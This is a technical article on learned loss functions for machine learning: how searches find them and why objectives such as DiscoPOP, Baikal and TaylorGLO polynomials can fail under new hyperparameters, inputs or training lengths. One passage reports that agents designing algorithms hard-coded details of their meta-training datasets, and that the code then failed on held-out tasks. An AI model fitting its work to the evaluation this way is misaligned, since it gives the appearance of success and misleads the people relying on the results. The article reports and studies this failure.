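# How reliable learned training objectives are outside the setting where they were found

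## What a learned training objective is and how it is found

A training objective, or loss function, is the function that a machine learning system minimises while it trains. It takes the model's output and the desired output and returns one number, the loss, which is low when the two agree. Training consists of many small changes to the model's parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. People wrote most of the objectives in common use by hand. A learned objective comes from a search or from data, and it can be a neural network, a formula or a few lines of code. Researchers find such an objective using a small number of datasets and models, then offer it for use on others, where it may or may not keep its advantage.

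Cross-entropy, the standard objective for classification, shows what such a formula has to do. A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. People who use a classifier usually care about its error rate, the share of examples it gets wrong. Gradient descent cannot work on the error rate directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers and leaves the error rate flat. Cross-entropy gives gradient descent a slope to follow, but it is a slightly different target. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) plots both quantities for a small logistic regression model, and their lowest points lie at different parameter values.

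That mismatch is one reason to look for another objective. The choice also deserves more care than it usually gets. Raymond trained identical small networks on one regression problem under five well-known losses, and each loss produced a different final model. Far more than five functions could serve as the loss, but practitioners seldom try even that many.

Raymond also argues that the generality of hand-written losses limits their performance on any one problem. Squared error has to work for every regression problem, although a practitioner has only one to solve. The argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learning algorithm beats another on average over all possible tasks, so better performance on some tasks implies worse performance on others. These tasks include random, structureless ones that nobody wants to solve, so an objective could still be better on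 everything people care about. But if a learned objective's advantage comes from specialisation, it is limited to the tasks on which the search ran, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reuse the objective elsewhere.

### The two loops

A search for an objective puts one training process inside another. Write φ for whatever the search can change in the objective: the weights of a small network, the coefficients of a formula, the text of a program. In the inner loop, a model with parameters θ trains for K steps under the objective L while φ stays fixed:

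θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α ∇L(θₖ; φ), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

Here α is the learning rate and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The outer loop looks for the φ whose trained models score best:

φ* = the φ that maximises E[ S(θ_K) ]

S is the final score, such as accuracy on held-out images, reward in a game or the judged quality of a model's answers. E is an average over the tasks in the search and over randomness in training, such as the choice of starting parameters. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) state the problem in essentially this form in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. Raymond writes it as a bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint on another, and averages over a distribution of related tasks.

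The search's only information about φ is that average, in which the network, the learning rate, K and the choice of S are usually constants. An objective that does well only at those values therefore gets the same score as one that would do well anywhere.

A small search by Lu and colleagues shows how one turn of the outer loop works. The language model GPT-4 proposed loss functions for classifying CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers first gave GPT-4 several established loss functions as code, each with its score, and GPT-4 wrote a new one. A program ran unit tests on the code, for example on the shape of its output, and sent back the error message if a test failed. Once the code passed, a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained with the new loss for five epochs, or passes through the training images. GPT-4 then received the network's validation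 accuracy and wrote the next candidate.

GPT-4 proposed cross-entropy with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Over successive turns, it adjusted the amount of smoothing, switched to a variant of squared error, and then combined the two ideas for a further gain. The best losses performed better than plain cross-entropy.

Running a complete inner loop for every step of the outer loop takes a lot of compute, so researchers cut the inner loop short. Raymond notes that partial training runs are the most common practice in the field. Researchers also limit the number of candidates they test. Lu and colleagues' main search for language model objectives evaluated about 100.

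### Ways to search

The search methods differ mainly in how they get from a score to a better φ. One option is to differentiate through the training run itself. Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, used a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units as the objective. It receives the model's prediction and the true value and outputs a loss. One inner step under this loss moves the model from θ to θ_new. The researchers then compute an ordinary task loss, such as squared error, at θ_new, and work out how a slightly different φ would have changed it. By the chain rule this is

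∂(task loss)/∂φ = ∂(task loss)/∂θ_new × ∂θ_new/∂φ

and, since θ_new = θ − α ∇L, the last factor is −α times the mixed second derivative of L with respect to θ and φ. In words, it measures how a change in the objective would have altered the step. The search moves φ downhill along this gradient and repeats. Later, on a new task, the task loss drops out and the model trains under the learned loss alone.

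The chain of derivatives gets longer with each inner step. Bechtle and colleagues found that updating φ after every step worked better than updating it after several. Raymond names two weaknesses of the approach: the gradient degrades as the inner loop lengthens, and the outer score must be differentiable, which rules out plain accuracy.

Evolution strategies avoid both problems by using only the result of each training run. They draw a population of slightly different values of φ, train a model under each, and shift the population towards the values that scored well. The inner loop can then be long, and S can be accuracy or total reward. However, a φ with more entries needs a larger population, and therefore more training runs. Researchers use this method heavily in reinforcement learning. *Project Auto-World* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that they have evolved loss functions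 for reinforcement learning because they cannot easily differentiate through such a complex process.

Symbolic evolution changes the structure of the formula as well as its coefficients. Raymond's method, EvoMAL, builds losses as trees from twelve operations, including addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, the logarithm and the hyperbolic tangent. It finds structures by genetic programming, which recombines and mutates the better trees, and then tunes the coefficients using gradients through training. The search replaces x₁/x₂ with x₁/√(1 + x₂²) and applies the logarithm to |x| plus a small constant, so that no candidate can return an infinite or undefined value, though a candidate can still train a poor model.

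When a language model proposes the candidates, as in the CIFAR-10 example, nobody has to design a space of formulas in advance, because the proposals are ordinary code. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning. A language model writes changes to the learning rules of three established algorithms, and the results of training runs determine which changes are kept.

Agents built on language models now also run such searches for language model training. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write and test 63 variants of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, on one small mathematics model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents more freedom. They receive a base language model and may choose any method of further training, including the objective.

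### Two families of objective

In preference training and reinforcement learning, a search for a training objective can start from a hand-written one, keep most of it, and vary one part.

Preference training adjusts a language model with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater chose and the other rejected. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. The central quantity is the log-ratio difference:

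ρ = (log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected))

If training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 0.5, ρ is 1.5. Because ρ is a difference, it also rises when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

The loss on the pair is f(βρ), where β is a positive constant and f is any function that turns one number into another. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). This choice comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. DPO uses βρ for that difference. Lu and colleagues explain that other choices of f give other known methods, with the hinge loss giving Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) and a squared loss giving IPO.

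| Method | f(z), with z = βρ | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If training starts from the reference model, every pair starts at z = 0, where all three losses push z up. The losses differ once the model has learned a pair. DPO keeps pushing z up with less and less force, the hinge loss stops at z = 1, and the squared loss pushes z back down once it has passed 1. A search over f is a search over such curves. DiscoPOP, the objective that Lu and colleagues singled out from their search, blends DPO's logistic curve with an exponential one.

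Reinforcement learning has no correct answer to compare with. A policy, the model that picks actions, tries things out and collects reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, builds its objective from two numbers for each action. The advantage A estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. The probability ratio r is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, so r starts at 1. PPO maximises the average of

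min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip replaces any r outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the expression grows with r up to 1.2 and is flat from there on, so there is nothing more to gain from making a good action likelier still. With A = −1 it goes flat once r has fallen below 0.8. The minimum matters in the remaining case. If a bad action has become more likely, say r = 1.5, the expression is −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, and the slope that corrects the mistake stays in place.

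Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3. Without clipping the average was −0.39, worse than random, though it was negative only because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah. This comparison was itself a small search over objectives, so a hand-written objective can also reflect the tasks on which its designers tuned it.

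*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the clip limits the incentive to move r but does not limit r itself, so updates for other actions can still push r out of range. Developers also use this objective on language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to improve on it. A search in this family can keep r and A and look for a rule to replace the clip.

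### Reward models are something else

A learned objective is easy to confuse with a reward model, which also comes from data, also returns a number and often sits in the same pipeline. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons until it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. Its input is a prompt and an answer. They then train the language model towards high scores, often with PPO. The objective is applied after the scoring. It takes probabilities and advantages as input and determines how far each of them moves the parameters. Developers could replace PPO with a learned objective and keep the same reward model, or change the reward model and keep the same objective. Training can go wrong because the reward model gives high scores to the wrong answers, but a bad objective can also ruin it when every score is right.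 The distinction is less clear for the loss networks that Bechtle and colleagues trained for reinforcement learning, which take states and actions as input and so can absorb information about what counts as success in a particular task.

### Settings, stability and reliability

The discovery setting is the combination of datasets, models, hyperparameters, training length and score used during the search. For the CIFAR-10 search, it was one dataset, one ResNet-18, five epochs and validation accuracy. An application setting is any setting where someone later uses the finished objective. Lu and colleagues tested their three best CIFAR-10 losses on other network architectures and in runs of 100 epochs, and the losses kept their advantage. Both tests used CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether the advantage holds on other images.

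Meta-training tasks are the tasks the outer loop may use, and meta-test tasks are those researchers hold back to judge the finished objective. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, give the example of a search that develops a classification loss on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The researchers then use the loss to train a new classifier on CIFAR-100. Although the network has not seen the unused test images from CIFAR-10, they could not serve as a meta-test task because the search used scores on CIFAR-10 to shape the loss. Goldie and colleagues find this problem in existing benchmarks for agents that design algorithms, which test each algorithm on the dataset the agent developed it for. Raymond also warns that a component learned on a single meta-training task is less likely to generalise.

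A learned objective meta-overfits when it does well on its meta-training tasks by fitting their peculiarities, and then does worse on meta-test tasks. Goldie and colleagues tested for this using agents built on three open language models, which wrote parts of learning algorithms, including losses, in fourteen areas of machine learning. They compared the results with standard implementations using Elo scores, which are relative ratings. The standard implementations rose from 1129 on meta-training tasks to 1144 on meta-test tasks, while the strongest agent fell from 1031 to 998. They interpret this as a sign of meta-overfitting, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and one of the weaker agents improved. The evidence was clearer for a cruder form of meta-overfitting, in which agents often hard-coded details of the meta-training datasets, such as array sizes, and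 the code then failed on meta-test tasks.

An objective is stable if training under it converges without collapse or invalid numbers. It is reliable if it keeps its advantage over a well-tuned standard objective across settings and random seeds. The Policy Focused Loss, a candidate from Lu and colleagues' preference search, was stable but not reliable. The search scored candidates on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. The Policy Focused Loss scored 7.900 and DPO scored 7.888.

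On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single-turn questions that was not used in the search, the model trained with the Policy Focused Loss won 8.2% of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the DPO model won 11.2%, with standard errors just under one point. Training with the Policy Focused Loss did improve the model, which beat its own starting point in 68% of comparisons, but the DPO model beat it in 79%. The Policy Focused Loss had led DPO on MT-Bench by very little. Two models both trained with DPO differed there by 0.078 points, more than six times that lead, so the Policy Focused Loss may never have had a real advantage. Even so, anyone choosing between the two losses by the search score would have picked the one that did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0.

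## Inputs outside the range seen during the search

An objective affects the trained model only through its slopes at the inputs it receives during an inner-loop run, so inputs that never occur in any run have no influence on the score. Suppose two objectives have the same slope at every input that occurs while a model trains under the first, and differ everywhere else. If both runs start from the same parameters with the same random seed, they take the same first step, so the objectives receive the same inputs at the second step, and likewise at every later step. The trained models and their scores are therefore identical, however badly one objective behaves at other inputs.

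Outside the range of inputs seen during the search, the shape of a learned objective depends on how it is written. A polynomial follows the same formula, a neural network extrapolates from its weights, and code from a language model runs as written. Nobody has tested the objective on these inputs before an application first produces them.

Ordinary changes can shift the inputs to a learned loss. A preference loss takes βρ as input, so raising β by a factor of 50 multiplies every input by 50 for the same ρ. A newly initialized classifier with n classes gives each class a probability of about 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. Fine-tuning can begin with probabilities that training from scratch with the same loss would never reach.

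### The shape of DiscoPOP's loss

DiscoPOP is a good case to work through, because its formula is short and its discoverers recorded where it failed. Lu and colleagues ran every training run of their preference search at β = 0.05. The objective, which they also call the log ratio modulated loss, is, with x = βρ and τ = 0.05,

f(x) = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · e^(−x)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) rises from 0 to 1 as u increases. (They print the formula several times, twice with a sign error. The version above agrees with their code at β = 0.05.) The first term is DPO's logistic loss and the second is an exponential loss, and σ(x/τ) sets the mix. Because τ is small, the mix changes quickly. The exponential has 2% of the weight at x = −0.2 and 98% at x = 0.2.

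Both losses fall as x rises, but their blend rises at x = 0. A small increase in x there shifts weight from the logistic loss, which is 0.693, to the exponential loss, which is 1. This shift contributes (0.25/0.05) × (1 − 0.693) = +1.53 to the slope. The logistic loss contributes 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 and the exponential loss contributes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the total slope is +0.78.

| x = βρ | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO loss | DPO slope |
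|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | −0.73 | 1.313 | −0.73 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | −0.62 | 0.974 | −0.62 |
| −0.2 | 0.806 | −0.41 | 0.798 | −0.55 |
| −0.12 | 0.786 | −0.01 | 0.755 | −0.53 |
| −0.05 | 0.808 | +0.65 | 0.718 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0.847 | +0.78 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | +0.29 | 0.668 | −0.49 |
| 0.07 | 0.878 | +0.03 | 0.659 | −0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.815 | −0.73 | 0.598 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | −0.61 | 0.474 | −0.38 |
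| 1 | 0.368 | −0.37 | 0.313 | −0.27 |

DPO raises x at every point. DiscoPOP's loss has a positive slope at x = 0, where every pair starts, so its first steps lower x. This makes the chosen answer less probable relative to the rejected one, the opposite of what preference training is meant to do. Lu and colleagues describe the gradients at this point as negative, but the formula gives a positive sign, so they may mean the direction in which an update moves ρ.

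The loss has a local minimum of 0.786 to the left of the start, near x = −0.12, and a barrier to the right that peaks at 0.878 near x = 0.07. Past the barrier, the loss falls towards zero, though it doesn't drop below 0.786 until about x = 0.24. A run that settles in the local minimum learns the preferences backwards, but its logged loss falls from 0.847 to 0.786, which looks like modest progress.

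DiscoPOP nevertheless trains well at β = 0.05, so most pairs must cross the barrier. Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex region might help by introducing a curriculum or some randomness, but they don't show how pairs cross. A plausible explanation is that all pairs share the model's parameters, so a step taken for some pairs also moves others, and a few cross by chance. The slope beyond the barrier is about −0.7, while the slope near the local minimum is almost zero, so the pairs that have crossed would dominate the updates and move similar pairs across too.

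In an experiment on film reviews, their count of where training pairs ended up fits this account. They report 92.4% of pairs above the barrier, 1.35% between the local minimum and the barrier, and 6.2% below the minimum. They label the two boundaries, −2.37 and 1.44, as values of βρ, but the numbers match ρ at β = 0.05.

They also propose that the local minimum traps pairs with noisy or wrong labels. A separate model had scored every review for positivity, and the two reviews in a pair differed by 0.98 on average for pairs between the minimum and the barrier, compared with 3.86 over all pairs. This is thin evidence, because reviews with similar scores are hard to separate under any loss, so a low ρ for such pairs does not show that the local minimum trapped them. The table behind the figures also contains an error. It gives a mean difference of 4.09 for the 6.2% of pairs below the minimum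 and 1.14 for the 92.4% above the barrier, which cannot average to 3.86. Swapping the two means gives the correct average, but would imply that the pairs below the minimum were hard to separate too.

In the original search setting, Lu and colleagues compared training statistics for DPO, SLiC, DiscoPOP and one other discovered loss. DiscoPOP was the least accurate of the four at ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one on evaluation pairs, although it scored slightly above DPO on the benchmark that guided the search. A barrier in the loss curve that leaves some pairs on the wrong side would produce this pattern, though other causes could as well.

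### What happens when β changes

β is an input to the objective just as ρ is, and the search used only one value of it. The code that GPT-4 wrote shows what this allowed. GPT-4's code computes the mixing weight as σ(ρ), without β. At β = 0.05 this is the same number as σ(βρ/0.05), so the search could not tell the two versions apart. At any other β they are different objectives. Lu and colleagues found the same fault in five of the seven losses they catalogued, and the code for the Policy Focused Loss contained no β at all. They rewrote the formulas so that β multiplies ρ before anything else happens, and used the corrected versions to test other values of β.

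In the uncorrected code, the slope with respect to ρ at the start of training is 0.077 − 0.75β. It changes sign at β of about 0.1, so at larger values of β a model no longer faces the barrier when training begins. When β is above 1, the uncorrected loss also becomes very large at very negative ρ, because the exponential grows faster than its weight shrinks. The corrected version avoids this. At β = 2.5 and ρ = −20, the uncorrected loss is about 10¹³, while the corrected loss and DPO's are both 50.

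In the corrected version, the curve depends only on x, so changing β stretches or squeezes it along the ρ axis. The table gives the two landmarks in units of ρ. It also gives the factor by which the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one must grow, relative to the reference model, before a pair reaches the top of the barrier.

| β | Local minimum at ρ | Barrier at ρ | Growth in odds needed |
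|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | +7.2 | 1,340 times |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | +1.4 | 4.2 times |
| 2.5 | −0.047 | +0.029 | 1.03 times |

At β = 0.05, a pair has to move against the slope through a fourfold change in odds. At β = 0.01, the change is more than a thousandfold, and random movement is unlikely to carry many pairs that far. At β = 2.5, the whole structure is so narrow that a single update can jump across it.

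Lu and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews. They used preference pairs to train GPT-2, a small language model already fine-tuned on such reviews, to continue the first few words of a review in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier scored the results. They tried nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, training for three epochs with each.

The runs converged for β between 0.025 and 1. At the low end, from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. Training with DiscoPOP therefore still converged at half and at twenty times the β used in the search, even though the model and data were also new and the learning rate was a hundred times higher.

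At β = 0.01 the model got stuck producing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect the run was caught in the local minimum on the left. The shape of the curve supports this explanation, because the first steps lower ρ towards the minimum at ρ = −11.9, where a model strongly favours the rejected reviews. A run that had learned too little would have stayed close to its starting point.

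At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, after which it read 0 and the model's outputs were NaN ("not a number", the result a computer returns for an undefined calculation). Lu and colleagues suggest that a large gradient in the non-convex part of the curve caused this, and propose gradient clipping, which shrinks any update whose gradient exceeds a set size.

The slope with respect to ρ is β times the slope in the earlier table, so at β = 2.5 it starts at about +2.0, fifty times its value in the search. DPO's slope at the same β is similar in size, starting at −1.25 and approaching −2.5 on pairs the model has badly wrong. But DiscoPOP's slope changes sign quickly, from +2.0 at ρ = 0 to −1.9 at ρ = 0.1, so consecutive updates can push the same pair hard in opposite directions. Clipping would limit the size of those updates but not change their direction, so it would not help with the failure at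 β = 0.01, where the gradients are small and point the wrong way.

Lu and colleagues attribute both failures to the search having used only β = 0.05. This explains why nothing in the search guarded against them, but not why 0.025 and 1 worked, since the search had not used those values either. The width of the barrier in ρ better separates the values that worked from those that failed. However, each reported reward is an average over ten rounds of generation from trained models, which doesn't show how often a new training run at the same β would fail. The published comparison of reward and divergence also covers only β from 0.025 to 1, so it doesn't show whether DPO worked at 2.5 or 5.

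### Overflow

Lu and colleagues do not mention a second possible cause of the invalid numbers. It follows from the formula and the way computers store numbers, but whether it affected their runs is conjecture.

A 32-bit floating-point number can be no larger than about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and bfloat16, the 16-bit format used in the search, has nearly the same limit. Once x falls below about −88.7, e^(−x) exceeds the limit and the computer stores it as infinity. The exponential's weight, σ(x/τ), already rounds to zero once x is below about −5. The code computes the two factors separately and multiplies them, and zero times infinity is NaN, even though the exact product is vanishingly small. One training pair with such an x makes the average loss of its batch NaN, which makes the gradient NaN and, after the next update, every parameter of the model.

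How far a pair's ρ must fall before this happens depends on β. The limit is −35.5 at β = 2.5 and −17.7 at β = 5. For an answer of 60 tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes), a ρ of −35.5 is a shift of about 0.6 per token in favour of the rejected answer, which a run that has gone wrong could well reach. At β = 0.05 the limit is about −1,774, a shift of about 30 per token, so each token of the chosen answer would have to become trillions of times less probable relative to the rejected one. No training run in the search could plausibly have come near that, so the fault could not have affected any candidate's score.

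Overflow alone cannot explain the collapse, because the slope pushes ρ back up when x is very negative, so something else must first move a pair there. A pair at x = −88.7 has a loss of 88.7, compared with 0.85 at the start of training, so a log would show a sharp spike just before the invalid numbers. The rapid reversals of slope could have caused the spike, and overflow could have turned it into a collapse. The recorded loss of 0 is harder to explain, because this kind of overflow would make the loss NaN.

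The two explanations call for different repairs. Computing the product as exp(−x + log σ(x/τ)), with a standard routine for log σ, avoids the overflow without changing the objective. At x = −89 the exponent is then 89 − 1,780 = −1,691, and the result rounds harmlessly to zero. Gradient clipping might prevent the spike, but it can't repair a gradient that already contains NaN, because the gradient's norm is then also NaN. Repeating the β = 2.5 run with only the product rewritten would show whether overflow played a part.

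### Polynomials and poles

Some researchers try to prevent such problems by restricting the formulas the search can produce. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, introduced TaylorGLO, which searches for classification losses among third-degree polynomials. For each class, the polynomial takes two inputs, the true label (1 for the right class, 0 for a wrong one) and the probability the network gives to that class. After terms that have no effect on training are removed, eight numbers define the polynomial, and an evolution strategy tunes them.

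They chose polynomials partly because their previous method, GLO, built losses as trees of operations, many of which had discontinuities or other defects (*Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, 2019). The best-known loss GLO found is Baikal, which came from a search on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. If h is the probability the model gives a class, Baikal adds −log h for each wrong class and −log h + 1/h for the right one. The term for a wrong class therefore goes to infinity as its probability goes to zero, so Baikal penalises near-certainty, which discourages overfitting.

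Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020) conclude in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* that Baikal is unstable at zero training error, where its gradients are infinite. A network trained with Baikal from the beginning never reaches that point, because the loss pushes it away as it gets close. But a network that has already fitted its training data perfectly under another loss would start there if a user fine-tuned it with Baikal.

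The slope is infinite with respect to the probability, but the network adjusts the scores from which it computes the probabilities, and the chain rule multiplies the slope by the probability. For a wrong class with a probability of one in a million, a slope of a million becomes a slope of 1 with respect to the score. These slopes are finite but can still be large. With ten classes, when the network is sure of the right class, Baikal pushes that class's score down with a slope of 9, while cross-entropy's slope is at most 1. Invalid numbers arise when the computer has rounded the probability to exactly zero, because it must then multiply zero by infinity, as in DiscoPOP.

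Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a polynomial and its slope are always finite on that interval. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report that every TaylorGLO training session completed without instability. However, completing a session is only weak evidence that training went well. Their procedure restarted a candidate's training up to twice if accuracy was below 15% at the tenth epoch, on ten-class problems where guessing gives 10%.

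Outside the interval seen during the search, a polynomial eventually goes to plus or minus infinity because its highest power outgrows the other terms. This happens whatever shape the search gave it inside the interval. TaylorGLO's search picks coefficients that score well. Despite the name, it has no given function to approximate near one point, as an ordinary Taylor polynomial does. The best loss it found on MNIST is centred at a label of 11.9 and a probability of −4.02, neither of which can occur.

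DPO's loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), illustrates the risk of using a polynomial when the input is unbounded. Its third-degree Taylor polynomial around z = 0 is 0.693 − z/2 + z²/8, since the cubic term is zero. At z = 1 the polynomial gives 0.318, and the true value is 0.313. The two would be hard to tell apart in a search whose training runs stayed between −1 and 1. But the polynomial rises after z = 2, and at z = 10 it has a value of 8.2 and a slope of +2, while DPO's loss there is practically zero. The polynomial is a squared loss like IPO's, with its target at z = 2, so it pulls back every pair that the model has learned well. A nonzero cubic term could do more damage, because a cubic falls without limit on one side, and training could then keep lowering the loss by driving z in that direction.

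This is a concern for TaylorGLO because Gonzalez and Miikkulainen suggest giving the polynomial further inputs, including the network's raw scores. Raw scores are unbounded, so the guarantee of finite values on a fixed interval would no longer apply.

### When a polynomial loss can start training

A polynomial can be finite everywhere that matters and still push the wrong way. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen derive a condition on the coefficients for the first steps of training. With y for the true label and h for the class's probability, the strength with which a TaylorGLO loss pushes that probability up is

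γ = c₁ + c_h·h + c_hh·h² + c_hy·h·y + c_y·y + c_yy·y²

where each c is a combination of the eight parameters. At the start h is about 1/n for every class, so wrong classes and the right class get

γ_wrong = c₁ + c_h/n + c_hh/n²

γ_right = γ_wrong + c_y + c_yy + c_hy/n

Their theorem states that a network cannot train if γ_right < (n − 1)·γ_wrong, but the last step of their proof presents the same inequality as something a viable loss must satisfy. A loss that TaylorGLO found on CIFAR-10 shows that they need the theorem's wording. Its γ_right is about −385.7 and its γ_wrong about −387. The right side of the inequality is therefore 9 × −387, or roughly −3,480, and the inequality does not hold. Under the proof's wording this loss would not be viable, yet networks trained with it reached 92.7% accuracy.

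Even in the right direction, the factor n − 1 is hard to defend. Take squared error with ten classes, for which γ_wrong is −0.2 and γ_right is 1.8. Now raise c₁ by 1, which amounts to subtracting each class's probability from the sum that makes up the loss. The probabilities add up to 1, so the loss changes by a constant and training proceeds exactly as before. But the two strengths are now 0.8 and 2.8, and since 2.8 is less than 9 × 0.8, the theorem declares squared error untrainable. Because the classes compete for a fixed total, only the difference between the strengths can matter. The right class gains at the first step when γ_right > γ_wrong, that is, when

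c_y + c_yy + c_hy/n > 0

The CIFAR-10 loss passes this test too, with a difference of a little more than 1.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used their condition as a filter, scoring any candidate that failed it as zero without training it. On CIFAR-10, the filtered search found slightly better losses for two networks, raising accuracy from 79.0% to 79.3% on AlexNet and from 92.7% to 92.9% on AllCNN-C. The filter made no significant difference on PreResNet-20. These gains don't confirm the theorem, because a filter that wrongly discards some good candidates can still save time overall. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also recommend doubling the population from 20 to 40 when using the filter, so a wider search may account for part of the improvement.

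Calling a loss "not trainable" because its first step goes the wrong way may also be too strong. DiscoPOP's first step goes the wrong way, yet it trained well over a fortyfold range of β. A wrong first step is a sign that the model has to cross a region where the loss pushes it the wrong way. Whether it gets across depends on how wide the region is and how much the updates vary.

The number of classes, n, is the important part of the condition when a loss is reused on new data. Suppose a search on ten classes produced a loss with c_y + c_yy = −0.05 and c_hy = 1. At the start of training the difference is −0.05 + 0.1 = +0.05, so the probability of the right class rises. On a dataset with 100 classes, the same coefficients give −0.05 + 0.01 = −0.04, so the first steps lower that probability on average. Probabilities near 0.01 also occur in ten-class training, but mostly for wrong classes once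 the network has learned something, whereas with 100 classes the right class starts near 0.01 on every image.

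## Training length and hyperparameters fixed during the search

An outer loop has to train a model each time it scores a candidate. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions*, put the usual size of an evolutionary search at 25 to 100 candidates in each of 25 to 100 rounds, or 625 to 10,000 training runs. Their full run for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1.81 hours on one graphics processor, so 10,000 of them would take about two years. Evolutionary searches therefore stop each run early, for example after 1,000 of 100,000 steps. Searches that differentiate through training are more tightly limited because they must keep every intermediate step in memory, and they often cover only one or a few steps.

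The winning objective is therefore the best one found for short runs with one learning rate and one optimiser, and it may be used where the training length, learning rate and optimiser are all different.

### Short-horizon bias

A setting that gives the best score after a few steps can be a poor choice for a long run. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues named this problem short-horizon bias and explained it with a model simple enough to work out by hand.

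The loss in the model is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. In each direction the bowl has a curvature h, which is large where the sides are steep, and the parameter θ in that direction adds ½hθ² to the loss. Training never measures the slope exactly, because each step uses only a small batch of data. The model represents this by moving the lowest point to a random position c at every step, with mean zero and variance σ². One step of gradient descent is then

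θ_new = θ − αh(θ − c) = (1 − αh)θ + αhc

Write A for the average of θ² over this randomness. Squaring and averaging gives

A_new = (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

The first term is the error left from before the step, and the second is the error added by noise. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best learning rate for the next step, A / (h(A + σ²)). This rate falls as A falls, because noise matters more near the minimum.

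With only one direction, the learning rate that is best for the next step is also best for the end of the run, because a smaller A now means a smaller A after any later step. Problems can arise when several directions share one learning rate. An example is a steep direction with h = 1 that starts at θ = 1 and a shallow one with h = 0.01 that starts at θ = 20, both with a noise variance of 1.

| Training | Loss from steep direction | Loss from shallow direction | Total |
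|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 steps at α = 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| 10 steps at α = 1 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 2.14 |
| 250 steps at α = 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 250 steps at α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 230 steps at α = 1, then 20 at α = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

After 10 steps the small learning rate has the lower loss, because it damps the noise in the steep direction. A search with 10-step runs would therefore choose it, although the large learning rate reaches a lower loss soon afterwards, at about step 15. Over 250 steps the small learning rate leaves more than half of the loss in the shallow direction, and its final loss is more than twenty times that of the schedule that stays at α = 1 for most of the run.

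Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, and let the momentum vary along with the learning rate. The schedule optimised for the final loss ended at a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule ended at 63.86, worse than even the best constant setting, which ended at 42.19. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. The bias therefore occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature, and they argue that most neural network training has both.

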